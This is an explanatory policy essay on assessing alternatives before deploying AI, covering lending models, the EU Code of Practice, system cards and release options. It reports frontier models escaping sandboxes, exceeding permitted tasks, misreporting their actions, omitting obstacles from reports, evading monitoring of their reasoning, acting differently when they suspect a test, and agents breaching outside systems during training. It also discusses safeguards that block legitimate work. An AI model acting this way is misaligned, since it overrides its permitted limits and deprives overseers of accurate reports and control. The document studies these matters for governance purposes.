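Pilots help with the Collingridge dilemma when harm appears early and on a small scale. A pilot of steam engines would have revealed smoke and burst boilers, but not climate change, which came from burning huge quantities of fossil fuel over many decades. Periodic reviews might eventually have detected the warming, but by then much of industry would have depended on coal.

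### Automated decisions and the option of not using AI

Another OECD example is software that helps doctors make decisions. The OECD suggests that the crucial question is which system, with or without AI, would be less biased, more evidence-based and more effective. The assessor then has to treat a doctor working without the software as one of the options, and count that doctor's mistakes too.

An automated system often takes over a task that people already do, so its function is easier to state than that of an entirely new technology, and at least one alternative exists, which is to leave the task to people. Several governments and standards bodies have written rules or guidance that could prompt a comparison with that alternative.

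The *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, advises organizations to consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" when they decide how to manage risks. This advice appears in the part about responding to risks that an organization has already identified and measured. An organization that waits until then to consider alternatives may already have paid for an AI system and lost interest in doing without one.

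Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support certain administrative decisions. In this scored questionnaire, a department reports whether it considered non-automated processes, why it preferred automation, and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The last question resembles the no-action option under NEPA. The score determines safeguards such as outside review and human involvement, but the department doesn't have to choose the least harmful process it describes.

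In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. If an agency couldn't measure the benefit of a system that affected people's rights or safety, it was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies. A memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, replaced it. Before agencies deploy "high-impact" AI, they must still write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit. Stating the purpose is the first step of an alternatives assessment, which must also compare the system with other options.

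The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, published model rules in 2022 for assessing algorithmic systems used by public authorities. They are a template for legislators and have no legal force of their own. For high-risk systems, the rules add independent expert review and public participation, which would give outsiders a chance to propose an option the authority had overlooked.

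The legal scholar Andrew Selbst had already borrowed this approach from environmental law in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017). He proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A department would evaluate how well the available technologies work and how each might discriminate, and the public could comment. Selbst accepted that this might not stop a department determined to discriminate, but he thought it would at least produce the information people needed to debate the technology.

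A police department could narrow this comparison, as the airport authorities and dredging planners did in earlier cases, by stating its purpose as predicting burglaries, so that every option is a method of prediction. If the stated purpose were to reduce burglaries, the department would also have to consider street lighting and better locks.

### The search for a less discriminatory algorithm

US employment law goes further, because an employer can lose a case for refusing a better alternative. Under the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, a job applicant can challenge a hiring practice for its "disparate impact", meaning that it disadvantages people of one race or sex, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

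The applicant first has to show that the practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. Regulators long applied a similar test to lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

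If the practice is a computer model, the alternative may be another model, called a less discriminatory algorithm. In the invented example below, a lender compares two models on 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 400 in each group would repay a loan. Both models reject everyone who would not repay, but each also rejects 100 people who would.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
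| Good borrowers rejected, group A | 20 | 50 |
| Good borrowers rejected, group B | 80 | 50 |
| Approval rate, group A | 76% | 70% |
| Approval rate, group B | 64% | 70% |
| Accuracy overall | 90% | 90% |

The second model closes a gap of 12 percentage points without approving fewer loans or making more mistakes, though it turns down 30 more good borrowers in group A. If the loans are equally profitable, the lender has no obvious business reason to prefer the first model.

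Models can differ in this way because the data often support many rules about equally well. One model may rely more on an applicant's income and another on past payments, so they make mistakes about different people. Even the random settings at the start of training can change who gets a loan. Black, Raghavan and Barocas discuss the consequences for developers in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). A developer who stops at the first accurate model may never learn that an equally accurate one would have treated a group better.

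Black, Koepke and colleagues, in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), argue that the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. The third step of the legal test puts the burden on the person challenging the model, who usually can't see the firm's data or the models it rejected. The firm can compare candidates much more easily while it is building the system. Their proposal would move part of the burden to the firm, as REACH places a burden on makers and users of listed chemicals.

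*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes limits to this search. With past data, where everyone's outcome is known, an analyst can almost always construct a rule that would have produced a smaller disparity. That rule may do worse with new applicants, so a fair comparison requires testing both it and the original model on data that wasn't used to build either one.

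Some combinations of accuracy and disparity are also mathematically impossible. Suppose 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, again with 500 applicants in each group. A perfect model would approve the two groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. Each mistake can narrow that gap by at most 0.2 points, so a 95% accurate model, which makes 50 mistakes across the 1,000 applicants, can't reduce it below 10 points. A lender whose model is already 95% accurate with a 10-point gap therefore can't find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

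Laufer and colleagues also show that finding the least discriminatory model at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable, but a firm can still look for a less discriminatory model without proving that it has found the best one. A more practical problem is that a model can satisfy the lender and reduce the disparity while leaving borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender could equalize approval rates by approving people for loans they can't repay. An assessor who counts only approvals and profit would miss the harm from default.

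The hardest disagreement is often over how much performance a firm should give up. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored the online lender Upstart under an agreement with the company and two advocacy groups. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model that might be slightly less accurate. The European Commission faced the same difficulty when it required substitutes for lead pigments to match them exactly. If a lender may reject any alternative that is even trivially less accurate, few alternatives will qualify, but a lender can't be expected to accept unlimited bad loans.

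The federal government has since moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the main federal rules on fair lending, proposed to state that the 1974 act does not cover disparate impact. An executive order can't repeal the 1991 amendments, so workers can still sue employers, though with less help from federal agencies.

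States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest Operations, after alleging, among other things, that the company failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. A lender operating in such a state still has a reason to look for a less discriminatory model, regardless of federal enforcement.

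## What do reviews of frontier AI releases compare now?

The first step of an alternatives assessment is to state the function of the product. A lender's model does one job, so an assessor can look for another model that does the same job with less harm. Stating the function is much harder for a frontier AI model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) than for a solvent, because the frontier model has many uses. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, a leading US developer, reports that a single new model designed three working electronic devices in testing and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

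What counts as frontier AI also changes over time. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) define it by capability and set no minimum for model size or the computing power used in training. They include agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

A release review is an assessment of a frontier model, by its developer or an outside body, before the model becomes available. The developer follows its safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a published set of rules on which capabilities to test for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The developer publishes a system card with the model, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

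### How a review works

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes a review from start to finish. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the working groups behind its July 2025 chapter on safety and security. The chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a provider can choose to follow the Code to help show that it complies.

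The developer first decides which risks to study. The Code requires four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights or infrastructure, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

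It then tests what the model can do. Testers may give the model questions and practical tasks, try to get around its safeguards, or measure how much it helps people do something dangerous. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a determined attacker may get past the safeguards. Qualified outside evaluators must also run tests, with some exceptions. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

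Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model from reaching anything outside it. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also more often produced statements that they might be in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

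The developer compares such results with its thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admits some uncertainty.

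A threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it. In *Claude Opus 5*, one of his blog reviews of system cards, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are "fully saturated". Models score so well that the tests no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one, and the company therefore has to rely on its general impression.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen what users send and receive, or limit who has access. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and blocks most risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos blocks less and is mainly for users the company has vetted.

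Next, the developer judges the risk that remains. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. All eight concern how likely harm is, or how well Anthropic can foresee or prevent it. The company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low after its models' behaviour in some cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

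Finally, the developer decides whether to go ahead. Under the Code, it may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The developer also writes the standard it has to meet. The Code requires it to settle its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but by then it may have seen many of the test results. It can revise the framework later if it publishes or files an explanation. The National Research Council's committee wanted chemicals assessors to record their decision rules before the technical work began. Anthropic changed two of its own thresholds before its August report, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good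 reasons to change a threshold, since researchers learn more about what the tests measure, but outsiders need to know how each model would have done under the old one.

### What the rules require

The Code's signatories acknowledge the precautionary principle by name, particularly for risks that science can't yet fully assess. According to Samwald and colleagues, the principle implies that a developer should consider trends in research and adoption when it looks for risks. The July 2025 chapter does not require developers to compare a release with other ways to serve the same purpose, so it is closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread statement.

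The Code does include alternatives to the planned release: a developer that finds the risk unacceptable may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But these come up only after the planned release has failed the risk test. If it passes, the developer can make the model available to everyone, even if a narrower release would have served nearly as many people with less risk.

The Code is stricter than NEPA in one respect. Under NEPA, an agency may go ahead whatever it finds, but a developer that follows the Code has to stop for as long as it judges the risk unacceptable. However, the developer makes that judgment itself, and the AI Office might not see the full report until the model goes on sale. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days after that, with a shorter one in the meantime.

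The Code also encourages developers to compare safeguards. They may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective, and they should look for methods that reduce a risk without sacrificing useful abilities. A developer might find a way to block help with biological weapons that interferes less with medical research. Developers are comparing alternatives here, but only among ways to release the model.

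California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement.

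The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from accessing other systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of making sure these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
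- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and audits.

None of the four involves comparing a release with another option. An auditor could find every control working as intended without considering whether the company should have released the model more narrowly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method, so the auditors' results may not be comparable.

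An earlier executive order came closer to treating delay as an option. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the June order asked companies to give the government early access to new models, partly so that the country could improve its cyber defences. A previous version allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, and the final one allowed 30. Delaying a release is useful if defenders use the time to fix flaws that the model can find. An alternatives assessment would have estimated the benefit of the other 60 days and what users would have lost by waiting. Politico, quoted by Semafor, instead described the shorter period as a lobbying victory for the industry.

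Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend that developers set capability thresholds before deployment and keep the ability to hand control to a person, reduce what the system can do, return to an earlier version or shut it down. Preparing these fallbacks is useful and would also give an assessor concrete options to compare with the release, but the recommendation covers switching to them later if the release goes wrong, not choosing between them at the start.

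### Comparing a model with itself and its predecessors

Reviewers already make many comparisons, most often between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The Code requires developers to report the difference, and outside evaluators may need access to both versions. If a model is dangerous only without its safeguards, the decision to release it depends on how reliably those safeguards work.

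For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well models can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The result helps show what an attacker might achieve by removing the model's training to refuse, but it can't show whether legitimate users could have met their needs in a less dangerous way.

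Developers also compare one set of safeguards with another. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If so, they are better in one respect and no worse in the other, which is the easiest kind of result for an alternatives assessor to use. But the robustness claim is the company's own, and the count of blocked requests is not enough to support it.

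A comparison with an earlier model can save a lot of testing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged Opus 5 in July 2026 by comparing it with Mythos 5. The company treated Opus 5 as having passed any threshold that earlier models had passed, and as not having passed a threshold if Mythos 5 had not passed it and Opus 5 was about as capable.

He accepts this reasoning provided that being faster and half the price of Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, doesn't change the answer. The condition matters because two models can be equally hazardous while people have much more contact with one of them. Chemicals assessors can overlook the same difference when they assume constant exposure. A cheap model may reach more people who want to misuse it, and each can afford more attempts. The Code lists the number of users among the possible sources of risk.

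Opus 5 also shows that a developer can sometimes create a less hazardous alternative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic chose not to train it on cybersecurity tasks. It was roughly as good as Fable 5 at much ordinary work but, unlike Mythos 5, could not combine software flaws into an attack. Because it was less dangerous, its screening could interrupt users 85% less often than Fable 5's.

An assessor could have used this to ask which tasks needed Fable at all. Mowshowitz doubted that the approach would work for long, and in one sense he was right. Two months later, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Anthropic's card. The two lines of models no longer differed much in hazard, at least on those tests, and Anthropic again had to rely more on safeguards.

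### The "similarly safe or safer" model

The Code formalizes the comparison with an earlier model. A developer can choose a safe reference model and treat a new one as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, and there is no other known reason to expect a materially higher risk. The developer may ignore a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.

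A model that qualifies gets a lighter review. For instance, the developer no longer has to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. This makes sense for a smaller version of a model that has already passed, since reviewers would learn little from repeating every test.

Under the Code, finding that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one is a reason to examine the new one less. The term suggests an alternatives assessment, in which finding a safer option is a reason to prefer it, but the Code doesn't require anyone to ask whether the old model, or a third one, would do instead.

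A model can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full review, provided it went on the market before the chapter's publication and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A developer therefore starts with a set of models that count as safe mainly because they are already in use. US and EU law have often treated existing chemicals in a similar way. In both cases, the practical reason is that reviewing everything at once would take years.

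The Code also limits which models qualify as references. The developer must know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards, so it usually can't use a rival's model without full access to it. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the review it skipped.

### When a rival's model sets the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The Code uses this idea without using the term. Its definition of cyber risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which a developer can judge only by considering what attackers can already do. Samwald and colleagues suggest studying the capabilities of other models on the market.

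This comparison comes closer to a no-action option than any other in a release review. The Forest Service made a similar comparison at Sandy Butte, where air quality would have worsened even without a ski resort. Ignoring what would happen anyway can lead to bad decisions, because users may switch to a less safe model if a developer withholds a fairly safe one.

Suppose people use existing AI models to carry out 20 serious cyberattacks a year. A developer has a new model, and the developer's framework allows any release that adds no more than five attacks. The figures in the table are invented.

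| Choice for the new model | Attacks a year using all models | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Don't release it | 20 | 0 |
| Give it only to vetted defenders | 17 | −3 |
| Release it to everyone with strict safeguards | 19 | −1 |
| Release it to everyone with light safeguards | 24 | +4 |

Two of the releases reduce the number of attacks because defenders use the model to find and fix flaws. That effect is plausible in principle. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Help Net Security that it had used successive Claude models to find bugs and had fewer left to find each time.

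All four choices pass the developer's test. If the developer had planned to release the model with light safeguards, its review could end once it had estimated a marginal risk of four attacks. An alternatives assessor would also compare the choices with each other. Moving from light to strict safeguards would prevent five attacks, more than the marginal risk the review examined. It would also inconvenience ordinary users, and the assessor would have to weigh that against the attacks prevented. Refusing to release the model would be worse than giving it to defenders, so the comparison doesn't always favour caution.

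The baseline can also rise with each release. If three developers in turn each add four attacks, the total goes from 20 to 32, though none exceeded the limit of five. A limit on the total would prevent this. But with a limit of 25, the first developer could release its model and the second could not, even though the two models are equally risky. The second could fairly complain, and every developer would have a reason to release first.

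Suppose next that one rival, whose model has hardly any safeguards, accounts for most of the 20 attacks. Attackers would carry out 15 attacks with the new model under light safeguards, but they would have carried out 11 of those with the rival's model anyway, so the developer counts only four. This estimate assumes that the rival will keep selling an unsafe model. If a regulator forced the rival to withdraw it, the new model would add all 15 attacks. US regulators relied on a similar assumption about the Tennessee Valley Authority's gas turbine.

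Some rules set a standard that depends on what a rival does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but they still compare OpenAI's safeguards with those of the less careful company. In the example, the rival has almost no safeguards, so light ones would easily satisfy the last condition.

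The Code has a narrower clause of this kind. Developers don't have to meet the Code's security requirements, which are meant to prevent model theft and leaks, for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little from the weaker model. The capability of the downloadable model is also unlikely to fall as a baseline, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

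This clause applies only to security, and the developer must still review the other risks of its own release. But it means that one company's decision to publish a powerful model can end another company's duty to guard a weaker one. An assessor who looked only at the second company would find no harm. Any harm would have come from the first release, which is when comparing options could have made a difference.

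### Two system cards

The table compares Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an older model from April 2026. The first column is based on the executive summary of Anthropic's card, and the second on Mowshowitz's review in *GPT 5.5*. Neither column lists everything the company tested or considered.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks examined | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, malicious instructions hidden in content | Disallowed content, attempts to bypass safeguards, unexpected deletion of data, acting without confirmation |
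| Compared with | Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in one test a version with reduced safety training | Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4-Thinking |
| Choices about release | The same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, and a temporarily wider margin in cyber screening | A Pro version with far more computing power, tested separately only for some risks |

These comparisons are all with other models or versions from the same company. To treat no release, delay or narrower access as alternatives, the company would also need to estimate the consequences of each in its card. For a three-month delay, these would include the work users could not do, the flaws defenders could fix in the meantime, and the chance that a rival would release something similar. For narrower access, they would include who would lose access and which older model those people could use instead.

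The wider margin for Opus 5.5 means the screening blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic says it is working to reduce the number of mistakes. If readers had figures for both kinds of error at several settings, they could judge whether the company had picked a reasonable one.

Another result in Anthropic's card shows why a single ranking of models would be hard to produce. In tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It was the most useful option and, by that measure, the least safe. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the production safeguards make up for the difference doesn't have to weigh usefulness against safety, but one who has to choose between models does.

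Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Mowshowitz found the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and wasn't confident that its tests would detect a new dangerous capability. He thought the model was unlikely to pose big new risks, but based this largely on his overall impression and other people's reactions. He proposed that each developer run every test that any of them runs. That would make the tests more robust and produce a table of hazards for rival models, like the ones GreenScreen and similar methods produce for chemicals.

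## Would a duty to assess alternatives change the risks examined before an AI release?

A duty to assess alternatives would probably widen the range of risks examined, though this is an inference from other fields, mainly chemicals and environmental law. A developer would have to compare its planned release with other options, estimating what users would lose under each one and which products they would turn to instead. It would not have to study harms that occur during training unless the duty applied before training began.

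### One release and six alternatives

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write programs that exploit them. The model is also the company's best at ordinary coding and office work. The company plans to sell it to everyone, with safeguards that block most dangerous requests. The table compares that plan with six alternatives. Its entries are judgments about a hypothetical case. A review of the planned release alone would fill only the bold cells.

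| Option | Misuse | Loss of control | Training and internal use | Lost benefits | Displacement to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | **Depends on how well the safeguards hold** | **Depends on the model's behaviour and on monitoring** | **Harm possible before outsiders have access** | Legitimate work that the safeguards block | Little |
| No release | None, unless someone steals the model | None outside the company | Same | All outside use | Customers move to rivals |
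| Three-month delay | Lower if defenders fix flaws first | Lower if the company corrects faults | Same, for three months longer | Three months of use | Some customers move |
| Cyber work for vetted users only | Lower | Slightly lower | Same | Security work by people without approval | Some security customers move |
| No internet access or ability to run code | Lower, unless users add the tools themselves | Lower, with the same exception | Same | Long automated tasks | Customers who want agents move |
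| Less capable model | Probably lower | Uncertain | Same if the stronger model already exists | The hardest tasks | Demanding customers move |
| Narrower or non-agentic system | Lower if it can't write exploits | Probably lower, but untested | Lower only if the company builds it instead | Many uses | Many customers move |

Even the third bold cell depends on the developer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", once a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level of dangerous capability. A review that starts at release could leave that cell empty too. A developer that estimates marginal risk also learns something about displacement.

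The training column barely changes from row to row because, by the time the company considers a release, it has already trained the model and its staff are probably using it. Only the last two options could avoid the risks in that column, and only if the company chose one of them before training the stronger model.

Restricting access to a model could lose its benefit if would-be attackers switch to a rival's model. Suppose general release would lead to 30 serious attacks a year and vetted access to six. Restricting access then prevents 24 attacks if the would-be attackers give up. If half of them switch to a rival's model and succeed just as often, it prevents 12. With half switching, the restriction increases attacks only if the rival's model makes them more than twice as successful. The argument that a rival will release anyway is therefore weak without some estimate of how many attackers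 would switch and how successful they would be.

### Options that developers have already used

OpenAI combined several of these options in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In a test against a hardened browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer.

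OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and promised other paying customers access "in the coming days". It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to include a wider group of vetted defenders later.

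Everyone else got a model with stricter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because separate screening backs up the refusals. OpenAI warned that its checks could also stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security, but gave no figure for how much. An alternatives assessor would need that figure, because blocking legitimate work is the main drawback of strict safeguards.

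Restricted access can also take different forms. In April 2026, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to around 50 organizations, while OpenAI ran a broader vetting programme with $10 million in grants for approved security groups, according to Dataconomy (2026). When Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it limited access to Mythos, the version that blocks less, but not to Fable.

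In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. The company had also sent 304 critical findings, with proposed fixes, to the maintainers of Linux.

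These results suggest an option missing from the table. If the function is to get flaws fixed, the company can run the model itself and report what it finds. Tickner and colleagues call this "function as a service". Defenders would still lose something, since OpenAI can't search a bank's private code without the bank's help. But a company can withhold a model and keep some of its benefits for defence, which a reviewer who starts from the planned release has little reason to notice.

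At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because in tests the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and sometimes misreported its actions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety. The day after shelving Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, in its place.

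According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on one coding test and came within 2.1 points of it on a test of computer use, at about a fifth of the standard price. But Sol failed 4.3% of a safety stress test, compared with 2.4% for Astra, and tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Astra. The Astra in this comparison appears to be the model already on sale, so the figures don't show whether Sol was safer than the model OpenAI had shelved. They do show why the table marks loss of control as uncertain for a less capable model, which may do less damage when it misbehaves but doesn't necessarily misbehave less often.

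Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra turned out to be a delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI may well have fixed GPT-6.1's faults during the delay, but for customers who already had GPT-6 Astra, the new model was not better behaved in every respect.

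OpenAI made these choices under its own rules, so they can't show what a legal duty would add. They show that a company can carry out such options within weeks. In the two Astra cases, the company changed its plans after a model had reached a danger threshold or failed a test. A duty to compare alternatives would matter more for a model that stays below the thresholds and passes its tests.

### Harm before release

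Between July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly reached outside systems without permission during testing or training. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and browsed US government websites. In September one agent got onto the internet and ran for about two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. California has since sued the company. The state alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

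OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If so, an accurate review of those products could still have missed this harm, because it happened in a test without those safeguards. An alternatives assessment triggered by release would also have missed it.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that systems used only inside AI companies are among the least regulated, because the rules apply mainly when a product goes to outsiders. He proposes a score, effective compute-at-risk, for how much damage a misaligned model could do. The score multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach (the share of users and systems it can affect).

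The score can serve as a rough guide to release options, though it was not designed to compare them. For example, a model with 100 units of computing power, an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.8 scores 72. Removing its tools might cut autonomy to 0.3 and the score to 24, while vetted access might instead cut reach to 0.1 and the score to 9. Because the same model would score close to zero in a sealed test environment, Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. The July breach supports this choice, since agents in a test reached a system that no one had meant them to reach. The score also does not measure benefits, so it could fill only part of the table.

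Reviews are starting earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development as a common feature of developers' policies. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), saying that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company's first embedded outside assessments also focus on training and internal use. But a safety case is an argument that one plan is safe enough, so starting a review earlier doesn't by itself mean that alternatives are considered.

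An assessor who compared ways to train a model would have had practical options to consider. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article from a Chinese technology news site, adds that the halt lasted 11 days and that staff can now stop a research system's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If models can learn what they need without live internet access, a less dangerous way to train them was available before the incidents.

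This is easy to see in hindsight, but an assessor in June might have listed the option and decided that the existing barriers were good enough. Barriers can also fail, as they did in September, when a model escaped OpenAI's network isolation through a configuration error.

A company that compares options before training a model faces the Collingridge dilemma, because it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise policymakers to assess risks early because the first design choices can shape a technology for a long time. A developer could do a rough comparison before a large training run and a fuller one before release, when it has test results.

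### Systems that answer but don't act

The last row of the table shows the most ambitious alternative. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers build "tool AI", which works out an answer, shows it to a person and leaves the person to act, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the work on the EU's Code of Practice, and several colleagues proposed a more specific design in 2025. One part of their "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. Developers would train it to understand the world rather than to pursue goals in it. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it to speed up scientific research and to check whether an agent's planned action is too dangerous to allow.

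In the hypothetical release, such a system could do part of the security work by reading a program and identifying the code most likely to contain a flaw, with a confidence estimate. A person could then test that code. Programmers have long used narrower tools that search for errors without acting on them, which is some evidence that this division of labour works. But those tools don't match a frontier agent that can find a flaw, test it and write the repair. The 2025 proposal is a research plan, so it can't establish that Scientist AI would perform as well as an agent or be safer.

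The design may also not stay safe in use. A customer could turn a question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a simple program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. An attacker could also ask it how to exploit a flaw. Removing a system's ability to act therefore reduces the risk that it acts on its own, but reduces the risk of misuse much less.

Customer demand also limits what counts as an alternative. Customers often pay for finished work, and OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra for complex projects such as financial models. A tool that answers questions might be an alternative for someone who wants advice about a contract, but not for someone who wants a system to complete a week's work overnight.

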